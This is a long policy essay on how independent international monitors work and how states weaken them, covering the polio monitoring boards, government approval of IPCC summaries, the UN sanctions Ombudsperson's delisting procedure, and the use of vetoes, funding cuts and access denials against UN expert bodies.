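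Advice can also gain force when someone with more power uses it. The European Court of Human Rights, whose judgments bind states, often relies on the torture committee's findings when it rules on prison conditions. Similarly, the UN's committee on atomic radiation, founded in 1955, assesses evidence and sets no rules, but the International Atomic Energy Agency uses its assessments to shape safety standards (Velasco, Fournier-Tombs and colleagues, 2025, *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation*). Funders can make a recommendation a condition of their next grant, and campaigners can quote it to a parliament or a newspaper. All of them need access to the text, which is another drawback of keeping reports confidential.

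The UN sanctions Ombudsperson has a stronger tool, a reversed default for some recommendations, but most monitors have to rely on persuasion.

### Two health boards

The Independent Monitoring Board for polio assesses the Global Polio Eradication Initiative (GPEI), a partnership of international agencies and funders. The monitoring board has the advantage that it is clear who should answer its criticism, because the GPEI has managers, a budget and an oversight board.

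Its members are senior enough to be hard to ignore. The chair, Liam Donaldson, was England's chief medical officer, and another member, Ala Alwan, was an Iraqi minister and a WHO regional director. People with such careers know how health agencies work and can reach their leaders, but they may find it awkward to criticise former colleagues.

Even so, the board has published conclusions that few governments or funders would welcome. The Independent Monitoring Board's 24th report, *The Glass Mountain* (2025), is subtitled "Only fresh thinking will now deliver a polio-free world". According to Dawn's *Global polio watchdog calls for ‘fresh thinking’ and ‘country ownership’*, the board found that traditional methods were yielding less and less after 37 years and $22 billion. It also wrote that Pakistan's apparent progress from 2021 to 2023 was probably a by-product of measures against Covid-19.

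One of its earlier recommendations shows that advice can work slowly. In November 2012 the board called for vaccination or vaccination checks for people travelling from the three countries where polio was still endemic, and wanted WHO's emergency rules to require this by May 2013. In May 2014, after declaring an international emergency, WHO recommended vaccination for travellers from countries that were exporting the virus. The board got much of what it wanted, but a year late. Polio had spread to more countries by then, and this may have persuaded WHO more than the board's advice did.

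The programme's public replies are harder to interpret, because a programme can welcome a report and agree with its diagnosis without acting on the more awkward recommendations. GPEI welcomed the 2025 report, agreed that falling donor support would create problems and promised "ambitious, operational shifts". It had also welcomed the previous report.

A better sign comes from GPEI's *POB Meeting* (2025), a list of decisions by the programme's oversight board. The oversight board gave the chair of the strategy committee until the end of 2025 to set up a system for prioritising recommendations from the monitoring board and other advisers and tracking what happened to them. The decision includes a named person and a deadline, which most advice lacks. But the monitoring board had already written more than 20 reports, so the decision also suggests that follow-up had been patchy.

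The Polio Transition Independent Monitoring Board (TIMB), a sister board that monitors how countries take over the programme's work as polio declines, does some of this tracking itself. Its *8th TIMB Report* (2025) has a chapter on the response to its previous recommendations, so readers can see which ones got no answer.

The Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, which WHO and the World Bank convened to monitor how ready the world was for health crises, had a much harder task. In its first annual report, in September 2019, the board warned of a fast-moving pandemic caused by a respiratory virus. The warning made almost no difference, and most countries were unprepared when Covid-19 appeared within months.

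The board cannot fairly be blamed for this, since no government could have rebuilt its health system between September and December. The deeper problem was that the board addressed its advice to all governments at once, so no particular government had to reply and there was no manager to assign a recommendation to. The board may also have been too close to its sponsors. Spark Street Advisors and UNU-IIGH thought that it could monitor the pandemic treaty, but only if WHO and others adapted it to meet their criteria for independence.

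The polio board has influenced the programme it monitors more than the preparedness board influenced governments, but polio has not been eradicated. Good advice can improve a vaccination campaign, but vaccinators still cannot reach areas where armed groups keep them out.

### Who controls the final text?

A monitor's influence also depends on whether governments can change its words before publication.

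| Text | Who settles the wording? | Who decides on publication? |
|---|---|---|
| Torture committee's visit reports | The committee, after hearing the state | The state |
| Annual reports of the proposed pandemic committee | Its members | The committee |
| Summaries of climate and biodiversity assessments | Governments, line by line, with the scientists who drafted them | Governments together |

A government that sees a draft can correct mistakes, such as a wrong date or a reference to a prison that closed last year. Giving it a vote on the wording is a much larger concession. A state accused of torture could not reasonably vote on whether the accusation was true. The case for government approval is stronger for scientific panels, because they assess evidence for everyone.

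The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), founded in 1988, has the best-known procedure. Governments nominate experts, who assess the published research in long reports that go through several rounds of review. The authors then draft a short Summary for Policymakers, which delegates from the panel's member governments (195, according to Velasco and colleagues) go through line by line until nobody objects. The authors attend and can reject a change that contradicts the underlying report. IPBES, the equivalent platform for biodiversity, founded in 2012, also has governments approve its summaries line by line, and it draws on Indigenous and local knowledge as well as published science.

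The argument for having governments approve findings is that they cannot easily disown them later. A negotiator who disputes a finding on sea levels has to explain why their own government accepted it a year earlier. Velasco and colleagues credit the IPCC's assessments with forming the scientific basis of the Paris Agreement on climate change. It is unclear how much the approval procedure contributed to this, because the quality of the science and the number of researchers behind it may have mattered more.

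Velasco and colleagues also list the drawbacks of approval. It brings political bargaining into a scientific summary, and governments may soften some findings or shift the emphasis. In Berlin in 2014, for instance, delegates removed charts that grouped countries' emissions by income level because several governments feared that others would use them in climate negotiations. At IPBES, land rights and Indigenous knowledge make agreement harder, since a statement about who looks after a forest well can sound like a statement about who should own it.

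The full reports limit this damage, because governments approve only the summary in such detail. The deleted emissions charts remained elsewhere in the assessment, so anyone can compare the two texts and see what the diplomats took out. But few ministers or journalists read a thousand-page report, so a finding cut from the summary loses most of its readers.

Assessments also take years. The IPCC's sixth assessment cycle ran from 2015 to 2023, and the first global assessment by IPBES, which governments approved in 2019, took about three years. Most of that time is spent reading and reviewing research, and approval takes days or weeks at the end. But governments control the timetable, and at meetings in 2024 and 2025 they could not agree when the main reports of the IPCC's seventh assessment should appear. Some wanted them ready for the next worldwide review of progress under the Paris Agreement,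 in 2028. Others objected that a faster schedule would make it harder for researchers and officials in developing countries to take part. That concern is fair, though a delay also suits any government that prefers to negotiate without new findings.

Slow assessment does less harm in climate science, where the main conclusions have been stable for decades, than in a field where a two-year-old finding may be obsolete. Velasco and colleagues argue that new technologies need faster reporting cycles, and the UN AI Panel has to report every year. Line-by-line approval would be hard to fit into that schedule. Governments could instead get a few weeks to comment on a draft, with their comments published next to the experts' text, much as the torture committee publishes a state's response with its report. This would let governments correct errors and record objections, and let readers judge those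 objections.

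## How does the Security Council's sanctions Ombudsperson work, and what has it achieved?

The Security Council's sanctions Ombudsperson reviews requests to be removed from the UN's list of members and supporters of Al-Qaida and Islamic State (ISIL). The office can only make recommendations, but the Council has never overturned a recommendation to remove someone. By March 2025, the office's reviews had led to the removal of 67 people and 28 organisations. Much of this influence comes from a voting rule that the Council adopted in 2011. The office is small and fragile, with one Ombudsperson on a consultant's contract and, as of 2023, two assistants.

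### Listed without a hearing

The Council first put an individual under sanctions in 2000, when it listed the Taliban leader Mullah Muhammad Omar for refusing to hand over Osama bin Laden. The list grew quickly after the attacks of September 2001. States must freeze a listed person's assets, refuse them entry and keep weapons from them. Listings have no fixed end date. A committee of the Council's 15 members decides most listings, and it did not hear from people before listing them. Biersteker and van den Herik (2026), in *Enhancing the Legitimacy of UN Security Council Sanctions*, quote a senior UN official who said that "no one thought about individual rights to due process at the outset". Officials had expected to list politicians and other prominent figures, not private citizens.

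At first, people on the list had no procedure for getting off it. From 2002 they could ask their own government to take up the case with the government that had proposed the listing, but they had no recourse if their government refused. In 2006 the Council set up a focal point, an office in the UN Secretariat that passed requests on to the committee without judging them.

By then the list faced legal challenges in the European courts. The committee had listed Yassin Abdullah Kadi, a Saudi businessman, in October 2001, and he challenged the EU's enforcement of the sanctions. He lost in 2005 because the UN Charter obliges states to carry out the Council's decisions and puts that duty above their other treaties. He won on appeal in 2008, and the European Court of Justice gave the EU three months to correct its breaches of his rights. The EU gave Kadi more information about the case against him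 and listed him again. He sued again, and in 2013 the court upheld its 2008 position.

These rulings meant that European governments might have to disobey either the Security Council or the EU's highest court. Diplomats also feared that if Europe stopped enforcing the sanctions, other countries would feel less bound by them. The Council created the Ombudsperson in December 2009 through resolution 1904. *Non-judicial adjudication in International Law* (Lang, 2021), which draws on interviews with diplomats who negotiated the resolution, reports that the Council never came close to creating a court.

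The new Ombudsperson could meet petitioners, gather evidence and report to the committee. But the committee still decided by consensus, so any one member could keep a person on the list, however weak the evidence. Before the Council renewed the mandate in 2011, Kimberly Prost, then the Ombudsperson, proposed changes that led to the reversed default in resolution 1989. Kadi came off the UN list in 2012 on the Ombudsperson's recommendation.

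### One petition from start to finish

Annex II of resolution 2734, which the Council adopted in June 2024, sets out the current procedure. Lionel Dumont's petition, case 109, began under the previous resolution and ended under this one, but the main stages are the same in both. The dates come from two of the office's half-yearly reports, *Report of the Office of the Ombudsperson* (Malanjum, 2024) and *Rapport du Bureau du Médiateur* (Malanjum, 2025). Richard Malanjum of Malaysia was the fourth Ombudsperson.

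1. **Filing.** The petitioner explains why they should not be on the list. They do not need a lawyer, though 64 of the first 112 petitioners had one. The Ombudsperson returns repeat requests that contain nothing new and sends the others to the committee. Dumont's went there on 28 December 2023.
2. **Information gathering: four months, with a possible extension of two.** The Ombudsperson asks for evidence from the state that proposed the listing, the petitioner's home state, committee members and the Monitoring Team, a group of experts who support the committee. This stage can be shorter if the states that proposed the listing do not object to removal. Dumont's took the full six months, until 28 June 2024.
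3. **Dialogue: two months, with a possible extension of two.** The Ombudsperson questions the petitioner, usually in person, and lets them respond to as much of the case against them as states allow. Dumont's dialogue ended on 28 October.
4. **Report.** The Ombudsperson sends the committee a "comprehensive report" with the evidence, the main arguments and a recommendation. The committee received the report on Dumont on 28 October, and Malanjum presented it in person on 23 December, after translation into the UN's six official languages.
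5. **Decision.** If the Ombudsperson recommends removal, the sanctions end 60 days after the committee finishes considering the report, unless the committee or the Council acts to keep them. Dumont came off the list on 21 February 2025, exactly 60 days after the presentation.
6. **Notification.** The petitioner receives the decision and a redacted copy of the report. Dumont's arrived on 19 March 2025, almost 15 months after the case began.

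Refusals take less time at the final stage. In all three cases it refused between July 2024 and March 2025, the committee decided on the day Malanjum presented the report.

The Ombudsperson assesses whether there is a reasonable and credible basis for keeping the petitioner on the list today, not whether they are guilty of a crime. Someone who once raised money for Al-Qaida can therefore be removed after breaking with it. The office's guidance, the United Nations' *For Future Petitioners*, suggests joining a disassociation programme, where one exists, to show that the break is real. Neither a conviction nor an acquittal in a national court decides the case, because the Ombudsperson examines the information behind the verdict and may draw different conclusions.

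States do not have to cooperate. In the two cases that closed between March and September 2024, seven states never replied to the office's requests. But their silence can help the petitioner. Under Malanjum's approach, once a petitioner had offered an explanation, the states that wanted to keep the listing had to provide information to counter it. Much of that information is secret, and the office has 22 standing agreements or arrangements for access to classified material.

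### How the reversed default works

Under the reversed default, the Ombudsperson's recommendation decides what happens if the committee cannot agree.

| Ombudsperson recommends | What the states do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Removal | Nothing for 60 days | The sanctions end |
| Removal | All 15 committee members agree to keep the listing | The sanctions stay |
| Removal | The committee cannot agree, and one member asks for the case to go to the Council | The sanctions stay while the Council decides, within 60 days |
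| Keeping the listing | Nothing | The sanctions stay |
| Keeping the listing | A member proposes removal anyway, and all 15 agree | The sanctions end |

Before 2011, any one of the committee's 15 members could keep a person on the sanctions list, even if the other 14 wanted to remove them. Now, if the Ombudsperson recommends removal, the committee can keep the person listed only if all 15 members agree.

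A member who disagrees can take the case to the Council, where decisions need nine votes and any of the five permanent members can veto them. The rules leave unclear whether a veto would block the removal. A permanent member could argue that it would, because the Council would be deciding "whether to delist". The petitioner could reply that the sanctions lapse if the Council has not decided after 60 days. Nobody has had to settle this, because no recommendation has ever been overturned.

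It would also be awkward for a government to go that far, because it would have to use political capital in the Security Council to keep one person's bank account frozen against the advice of an independent reviewer who had seen the evidence. Few individual cases matter that much to a government, which probably explains part of the office's success.

The rule does not help a petitioner whom the Ombudsperson turns down. Removal then needs the agreement of all 15 members, as it did before 2011. The petitioner's best option is to file again with new information.

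### What the numbers show

By September 2024 the office had accepted 111 petitions, and 102 of them had gone through the full process. The committee granted 71 and refused 31. By March 2025 it had granted 72 of 105, or 69 percent. The committee removed another entry from the list in June 2025, according to *Security Council ISIL (Da'esh) and Al-Qaida Sanctions Committee Removes One Entry*, a UN notice republished by Bahamas Customs.

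The rate has fallen steeply over time, which the overall figure does not show. The table compares the March 2025 totals with those in two of the office's earlier reports, United Nations (2016) and United Nations' *Letter dated 16 December 2021 from the Ombudsperson* (2021).

| Period | Granted | Refused | Share granted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start to July 2016 | 50 | 12 | 81% |
| August 2016 to mid-December 2021 | 15 | 11 | 58% |
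| Mid-December 2021 to March 2025 | 7 | 10 | 41% |
| Total | 72 | 33 | 69% |

The most likely explanation is that the people with the best cases applied first. The committee had listed many people in the two or three years after September 2001, before anyone independent could check the evidence, so the first petitions probably included many of the weakest listings. The evidence against those still listed may be stronger, and some are applying for a second time. But the figures would look much the same if later Ombudspersons had been more cautious, or if states had started to provide better evidence. Because the case reports are confidential, outsiders cannot tell these explanations apart. The last period also has only 17 cases, so a few different decisions would change the rate a lot.

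The grant rate of about 70 percent covers only people who apply, so it does not show that 70 percent of the list is wrong. Suppose a list has 200 names, 40 of them with weak evidence. If 30 of those 40 people apply, along with ten of the other 160, and the Ombudsperson judges every case correctly, the grant rate is 75 percent even though 80 percent of the listings are sound. Applicants also differ from other listed people in more than the strength of their cases, since some listed people may not know that the office exists. Malanjum thought this could explain the small number of petitions, and tried to publicise the office, especially in South-East Asia. The office accepted no new petitions between late March and late September 2024, and only one in the next six months.

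A removal does not prove that the original listing was a mistake either, because the person may have changed since. But the record does show that the office does more than approve the committee's listings. In 72 cases, the committee, whose members include some of the world's most powerful states, removed people or organisations from a terrorism list after an outsider had reviewed the evidence.

The committee's record of never overturning an Ombudsperson's recommendation is more impressive but harder to interpret. The office's page on the United Nations website reported this record in 2024, and Biersteker and van den Herik found the same in 2026. States may have found the reports convincing, or they may have disagreed and lacked the votes. Ombudspersons may also have avoided recommendations that would cause a dispute, although there is no direct evidence of this. Malanjum told the committee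 in November 2023 that nobody had ever approached him, directly or indirectly, about how to do the job. But in September 2024 he wrote that states should not "attempt to influence or coax" the Ombudsperson towards an outcome, and that he could not tell them in advance which way a pending case was going, which suggests that somebody had asked.

### An independent reviewer on a consultant's contract

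The reversed default protects the Ombudsperson's recommendations, but the Ombudsperson has no comparable protection. Malanjum (2023) described this problem to the committee in detail in *Remarks of Ombudsperson, Mr. Richard Malanjum, following Secretariat Briefing*.

The UN classifies the Ombudsperson as a consultant. In principle the appointment is for a fixed term, but in practice the Ombudsperson works under a series of contracts of varying length, with no guarantee of renewal. The UN's Department of Political and Peacebuilding Affairs manages these contracts. Under its guidelines for consultants, the department also gives the Ombudsperson "substantive advice, guidance and support" and evaluates their performance to decide whether they are suitable to continue. This makes the Ombudsperson look less independent, just as a judge would if a government ministry evaluated them in this way.

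The two assistants belonged to the same department, and Malanjum had no managerial authority over them. The office has had its own budget since 2019. The department still had to approve every trip in advance, but it had never blocked one. Because the Ombudsperson is not a staff member, Malanjum also had no UN travel document, and several states do not recognise a UN official's legal immunity without it. This is dangerous because the job involves flying to other countries to interview suspected terrorists and ask security services for their files.

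According to Malanjum, the Secretariat replied that it had taken informal steps to make the office more independent in practice and would look for others. He accepted that these steps had helped, but objected that they depended on the goodwill of the officials then in post, whose successors could drop them at any time.

The Council responded modestly in June 2024, asking the Secretariat in Resolution 2734 to "further strengthen" the office, where earlier resolutions had said "continue to strengthen". Its changes to the procedure were more useful. Petitioners now get a redacted copy of the full report instead of a summary, and states that supplied evidence can read the report as soon as the committee does. Malanjum reported in September 2024 that the Secretariat increasingly let him manage the staff, but that he still lacked full autonomy and had no deputy to protect the staff's independence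 in his absence.

The UN's shortage of cash then made things worse. In *Letter dated 21 June 2024 from the Secretary-General*, Guterres (2024) had reappointed Malanjum until February 2027, the longest service UN rules allowed. Nine months later Malanjum reported that the contract depended on budget approval and that the UN could not guarantee money for longer periods. In one case the Secretariat could not pay for the trip to see the petitioner, so Malanjum had to cancel the interview and meetings with a character witness and the authorities. The committee agreed to an exceptional two-month extension, and Malanjum made the trip once money became available. The dates suggest that this was case 110, in which the report reached the committee almost six months after information gathering ended, instead of within the usual four. Slow translation also delayed decisions on whether to accept petitions.

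None of this required a government to interfere. But a travel freeze can deny a petitioner a fair hearing as easily as political pressure can, and an Ombudsperson who is unsure of getting another contract has a reason to avoid conflict with the department that issues it. Giving the Ombudsperson one contract for the whole term, a ring-fenced travel budget and the power to choose and manage the staff would fix these problems at little cost, since the office has only three people.

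### Who holds the office now, and what happens in 2027?

Malanjum resigned on 4 March 2025, effective 1 October. In his report to the Council, he gave no reason but said the long notice would give the Secretariat enough time to find a successor without a gap. The new Ombudsperson, Vera Ngassa, spent more than 36 years as a prosecutor and judge in Cameroon, according to *Cameroonian born, Vera Ngassa appointed UNSC Ombudsperson* in The Sun, a Cameroonian newspaper.

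Malanjum had good reason to worry about a gap. A legal officer wrote the office's update for the six months to February 2018 because there was no Ombudsperson (United Nations' *Update of the Office of the Ombudsperson* (2018)). The Secretary-General did not announce the next appointment, of the Swiss judge Daniel Kipfer Fasciati, until late May (United Nations' *Letter dated 24 May 2018 from the Secretary-General* (2018)). Petitioners had to wait, since only an Ombudsperson can make the recommendation that triggers the reversed default. The letter also shows that the Secretary-General consulted the sanctions committee before making the appointment, so the states whose decisions the Ombudsperson reviews have a say in who is appointed.

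The office's mandate runs until 17 June 2027, and the Council intends to review it by 17 May. The Council renewed the mandate in 2024 by 14 votes to none, with Russia abstaining, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Extends Mandate for Ombudsperson, Monitoring Team of Sanctions Regime* (2024). Russia objected to new wording that linked sexual violence to terrorism, which had nothing to do with the Ombudsperson. Votes on this subject had usually been unanimous, and the abstention shows how an unrelated dispute could endanger the office, since any permanent member can veto a renewal.

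If that happened, the sanctions would continue without the Ombudsperson. Listed people would lose the only independent review the UN offers them, and the European courts would have to reconsider whether the EU could lawfully enforce the list. Governments that value the sanctions therefore have a strong reason to renew the office. The same resolution also renews the Monitoring Team, which the committee relies on for information, so a government that vetoed it would lose both. Still, the Council has protected the Ombudsperson's recommendations against deadlock, but not the office itself. It could protect the office with a rule that the mandate continues until the Council votes to end it.

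### Can the office stand in for a court?

Lawyers who study the sanctions disagree about the Ombudsperson. Prost and the legal scholar Devika Hovell argue that the office gives listed people roughly what a court would, in a form the Security Council can accept. Hovell considers it better than a court for this purpose because it leaves room for the Council's political judgement about terrorism. But Ben Emmerson, a former UN special rapporteur on counter-terrorism and human rights, insisted on a body with objective independence whose decisions states accept as final. Gavin Sullivan calls the office a fig leaf that restored the reputation of a system incompatible with the rule of law.

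Lang thinks both sides exaggerate. He accepts almost every formal criticism: the Ombudsperson has no institutional independence, cannot force states to hand over evidence, follows an informal procedure and cannot issue binding decisions. But he concludes from practice that the office is still a "surprisingly effective" way of deciding cases. He interviewed the current and former Ombudspersons, their staff, petitioners' lawyers, members of the Monitoring Team and diplomats from the committee. A request to interview a former petitioner failed, so the study lacks direct testimony from petitioners, who could best say whether the hearing felt fair.

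The possibility of a political override is the easier objection to answer, because nobody has used the power since the rule took effect in 2011, and an unused power matters little to someone whose bank account has been unfrozen. Speed and access also count in the office's favour. Kadi needed lawyers and almost seven years to win the first important judgment in the EU courts, and he was still on the UN list when he did. Dumont's petition took less than 15 months. Critics can fairly reply that petitioners do not fully have a right if it depends on the restraint of 15 governments, and that the override may first be used in the kind of case where a petitioner most needs protection.

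Secret evidence is a more serious problem. Suppose an intelligence service reports that a petitioner met an Al-Qaida financier at a certain hotel on 3 May. The petitioner may have a passport stamp proving they were in another country, but will not know to produce it unless someone mentions the date. If the state forbids this, the Ombudsperson can ask how the service knows and look for contradictions, but cannot ask the petitioner where they were that day. Petitioners now receive a redacted report, but only after the decision, so it helps mainly with a second petition. Courts face the same difficulty in terrorism cases, and some, including those in Britain, appoint a security-cleared lawyer to challenge secret evidence on behalf of the person who cannot see it, but the Ombudsperson's procedure has nobody in that role.

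The office also cannot rule that a petitioner should never have been listed, as a court could. Malanjum said explicitly that the reports do not review the original decision to list someone. A person whom the committee listed by mistake, and who spent ten years without access to their money, comes off the list through the same process as a fundraiser who was listed correctly and later repented.

European court rulings on the procedure have been mixed. The 2013 judgment in Kadi's case held that the UN's procedure did not guarantee effective judicial protection. Malanjum, however, cited a 2016 EU judgment, in a case brought by Mohammed Al-Ghabra, as recognition that the Ombudsperson's office makes the sanctions more legitimate and is the right place to request removal from the UN list.

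On balance, Lang is right about removals. The Council was never going to create a court, and the Ombudsperson is a good substitute for people who mainly want to get off the list, but a poor one for those who want to confront the evidence or clear their name. The easiest weakness to fix is the Ombudsperson's lack of institutional independence, which Lang's critics also stress. It has less to do with the choice between a court and an ombudsperson than with the terms of the Ombudsperson's UN contract.

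### People on the other sanctions lists

The Ombudsperson covers only the Al-Qaida and ISIL list. Most of the people and organisations under UN sanctions are on other lists, which deal with armed conflicts or weapons programmes, and they can turn only to the focal point.

The Council had practical reasons for this limit in 2009. The Al-Qaida list was the largest and had caused most of the lawsuits. Diplomats also worried that independent removals could interfere with peace talks, since the promise of coming off a list can persuade a militia leader to negotiate. That concern is fair for militia leaders, but it does not apply to people listed through mistaken identity, who suffer the same harm whichever list they are on.

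People without access to the Ombudsperson increasingly went to court between 2010 and 2017, according to a 2018 UN University study cited by Biersteker and van den Herik. At an informal meeting in April 2022, Council members broadly but not unanimously supported extending the Ombudsperson's mandate to all the sanctions lists. In its new sanctions resolution on Haiti that October, the Council said it intended to consider letting the Ombudsperson receive requests from people on the Haiti list. In the renewed resolution a year later, it promised only to develop fair procedures, including through the focal point.

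In July 2024 the Council unanimously strengthened the focal point instead, through resolution 2744 (United Nations 2024). It also set up a working group on sanctions and told the Secretary-General to appoint someone as focal point within three months. Biersteker and van den Herik consider this a significant improvement but think it leaves some of the legitimacy problem unsolved. The Council did not extend the reversed default to the other lists, so a single government can still keep a person on one of them.

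## How can states weaken or end a body that is independent on paper?

A government that wants to weaken a monitor can pay its UN dues late, keep the experts out of the country or put pressure on one of them. It can also vote against renewing the monitor's mandate, which is the only one of these methods that ends the body openly. Governments have done all of these since 2024.

### Letting the mandate expire

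The Security Council's panel on North Korea investigated breaches of UN sanctions, and the Council had to renew it every year. The Secretary-General appointed its eight members (Arms Control Association, *Russia Ends North Korean Sanctions Panel*). One of them was Russian. In early 2024 the panel disclosed that it was looking into reports of arms transfers between North Korea and Russia, which both countries denied. Russia vetoed the panel's renewal a few weeks later (Bottollier-Depois, 2024, *Russian veto ends monitoring of UN’s N.Korea sanctions*).

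The Council postponed the vote from 22 to 28 March to allow more negotiation, but Security Council Report's *DPRK (North Korea): Vote on Panel of Experts Mandate Renewal* (2024) recorded no sign of a revised text. Russia had wanted the sanctions themselves to expire unless the Council renewed them. Its ambassador argued that the panel added nothing and played along with the West, according to China Daily (2024). South Korea's ambassador compared Russia's veto to "destroying a CCTV to avoid being caught red-handed", Dawn reported. In the *Joint Statement Following Russia's Veto of the Mandate Renewal* (2024), published by Japan's Permanent Mission to the United Nations, five governments accused Russia of trying to silence investigations into its own violations as well as North Korea's.

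The Associated Press (2024) pointed out that the sanctions remained in force after the panel's mandate ended in April 2024. States must still enforce them, but no UN panel reports on which states fail to do so. CSIS's *Russia's Veto* (2024) describes the veto as arguably the third step in a systematic Russian effort to undermine the sanctions.

In October 2024 eleven governments, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team outside the UN to replace the UN panel of experts on North Korea. Its first report, in May 2025, covered military cooperation between North Korea and Russia. Russia cannot veto the team, but the team is not independent in the way the panel was, because its members are governments that are all critics of North Korea. Russia can dismiss their findings as partisan more easily than those of a panel with a Russian member.

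The other recent renewals show how much depends on the voting rule:

| Mandate | Vote | In favour | Against | Abstaining | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea panel | March 2024 | 13 | 1 | 1 | Ended |
| Sudan panel | February 2025 | 13 | 0 | 2 | Renewed |
| South Sudan panel | May 2025 | 9 | 0 | 6 | Renewed |
| Special rapporteur on Eritrea | July 2026 | 23 | 6 | 17 | Renewed |

The panels on North Korea and Sudan each had 13 supporters, but the North Korea panel ended because its single opponent had a veto. The South Sudan panel was renewed with exactly the nine votes in favour that a Security Council resolution needs. Algeria, Sierra Leone, Somalia, China, Pakistan and Russia abstained, according to Eastern Mirror's *UN Security Council renews sanctions against South Sudan* (2025). If one more member had abstained, the resolution, which also renewed the arms embargo, would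 have failed without a single vote against it.

Abstentions do less damage in the Human Rights Council, which counts only votes for and against and gives no member a veto. The votes of 23 of its 47 members were therefore enough to keep the Eritrea mandate for another year (UN Geneva, 2026).

The argument over Sudan's panel was partly about dates, because the Council extended the panel until March 2026 although the sanctions it monitored were due to expire in September 2025. Radio Tamazuj's *UN Security Council renews Sudan sanctions panel for one year* (2025) reports that several members who voted in favour wanted the two dates to match. Russia called it "unacceptable" to ask for reports beyond the life of the sanctions. China said that a single six-month extension of either the panel or the sanctions would solve the problem.

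Giving a panel the same expiry date as the sanctions it monitors would protect it from the kind of veto Russia used in 2024. The sanctions on North Korea have no end date, so Russia could end the monitoring panel and leave the sanctions in place. If both had depended on the same vote, governments that wanted one would have had to accept the other. But South Sudan shows that this arrangement also lets governments with doubts about an arms embargo end the panel along with it.

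### Running out of money

The treaties that created the UN's human rights committees do not expire, so the committees need no renewal votes, but states can still weaken them by failing to pay their UN dues in full and on time. Those dues, which the UN charges every member state, are the main source of money for the committees' meeting rooms, interpreters and staff. The women's rights committee blamed its lost sessions on late and incomplete payments, according to PINA. The UN had already warned in April 2019 that six of the ten committees would very likely lose sessions that year, according to Scoop's *UN budget shortfalls seriously undermine work*.

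In 2025 the UN human rights office had $90 million less than it needed and lost 300 jobs, according to *UN human rights office in "survival mode" amid major funding cuts* (Le Poidevin, 2025). Six committees each had to cancel one of their three annual sessions, ISHR reported. The Committee against Torture, which had never before cancelled a session for lack of cash, postponed six country reviews and 30 individual complaints, according to *UN financial crisis*, ISHR's running record of the cuts. The Human Rights Committee faced almost eight months without a meeting in Geneva, its representatives told states in a meeting that UN Geneva (2025) summarised.

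| | Earlier figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews of states by treaty bodies | 145 in 2024 | 103 in 2025 |
| Country visits per special procedures mandate | 2 a year | 1 a year |
| Disability committee's meeting days per session | 20 | 12 |
| State reports awaiting review | 346 in June 2024 | 332 in January 2026 |
| Individual complaints awaiting a decision | 1,899 in June 2024 | 1,530 in June 2025 |

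The last two rows make the pattern less clear. The number of reports awaiting review fell from 346 in June 2024 to 316 a year later, according to the United Nations (2025). It rose to 332 by January 2026, after the autumn cancellations, but was still lower than before the worst of the cuts. At the 2025 rate of 103 reviews a year, the committees would need more than three years to clear the backlog even if no state sent another report, compared with a little over two years at the 2024 rate.

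The cuts continued into 2026. Gómez Rodríguez (2026) reports in *The UN Human Rights System is Running out of Money* that committees lost 30 weeks of sessions and 46 reviews were deferred between July 2025 and March 2026. The women's rights committee then lost its summer session, according to IWRAW Asia Pacific's *Beyond the UN's walls*.

Visits suffered more than the review of written reports. A committee can read a late report the next year, but it cannot go back to see how guards treated prisoners during the year it missed. The UN's torture prevention subcommittee, which inspects prisons, made only four visits in 2025 across 96 states, according to Child Rights Connect's *38th Annual Meeting of Chairpersons of Human Rights Treaty Bodies*. At that rate, each state would get a visit every 24 years. The Council of Europe's anti-torture committee, which has similar powers but is funded separately,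 made 22 country visits in the same year.

A shortage of staff and money can also end a task that states have formally approved, without any government having to vote against it. The Human Rights Council asked its commission of inquiry on Israel and the Palestinian territories for reports on arms transfers and on settlements. According to ISHR's record, the commission could not produce either report because it lacked staff and money, and both mandates have since expired.

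Temporary savings can become permanent. The UN froze hiring because it was short of cash, which left posts at the human rights office vacant. States then cut 117 posts from the office's 2026 budget, nearly all of them vacant because of the freeze. By early February the office had received only a fifth of that smaller budget.

This doesn't prove that governments set out to silence the committees. The shortage affected much of the UN, including bodies that every government likes, and some states pay late because of their own budget problems. But a shortage affects a monitor the same way whatever the motive, and the system gives large contributors a lot of influence. The United States is responsible for 22 percent of the UN's regular budget, so one late payment from it can disrupt committees that examine almost 200 countries.

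Officials also have some choice over what to cut. The disability committee could not hold its March 2026 session as planned because the UN office in Geneva had no money for sign language interpretation and captions. After the president of the Human Rights Council complained, the Secretariat found the money by changing its priorities. Several committee chairs had looked for emergency funding to save their autumn 2025 sessions, but the Human Rights Committee found the UN's rules too rigid to deal with the emergency. Those rules have a purpose, since a committee that relied on a few rich donors would have reason to be careful about criticising those donors.

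### Keeping the experts out

A government can usually block a visit without refusing outright, by leaving the request unanswered or failing to agree on dates. The Human Rights Council keeps renewing the mandate of its special rapporteur on Eritrea, but Eritrea has never admitted the rapporteur. In July 2026 the Council again urged it to cooperate. The rapporteur has to rely largely on people who have left the country and may know little about recent events.

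States can weaken a monitoring body almost as much by delaying access as by refusing it. After UN experts turned down a restricted visit to Guantánamo Bay in 2005, the United States did not let a special rapporteur meet the detainees there until February 2023. By then, just over 30 of the nearly 800 prisoners once held there remained. The visit led to a public report on their treatment, but it came too late to help most of the people the experts had wanted to see.

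A legal right of entry makes it harder for a state to refuse inspectors, but the state can still do so. Australia accepted the torture prevention subcommittee's right to inspect its prisons when it joined the treaty. When officials later kept the subcommittee out of several places of detention, it had no power to force entry. It suspended its visit in October 2022 and later cancelled it.

Governments can also withhold information. Special rapporteurs write to them about individual cases, such as the arrest of a lawyer, and in some years they have left about half of these letters unanswered. States do better with the reports they owe to treaty committees, at least under the women's rights convention. IWRAW Asia Pacific cites UN figures for 2025 showing that ten of the treaty's 189 member states had overdue reports. But sending a report late made little difference to a state, because the committee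 already had 33 reports waiting for review.

Lack of money makes a state's refusal to admit experts more effective. Special procedures experts still made 22 visits to 24 states in the first half of 2025, according to the United Nations. But when experts can each make only one visit a year, they have little reason to spend months negotiating with a government that may never agree. They will tend to go where they are welcome, and the most closed countries will get even less scrutiny.

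### Punishing the expert

International law gives UN experts some personal protection. In Mazilu's case, the International Court of Justice held in December 1989 that an expert's privileges apply even in their own country. The Romanian government fell a week later, so Romania's willingness to comply was never really tested.

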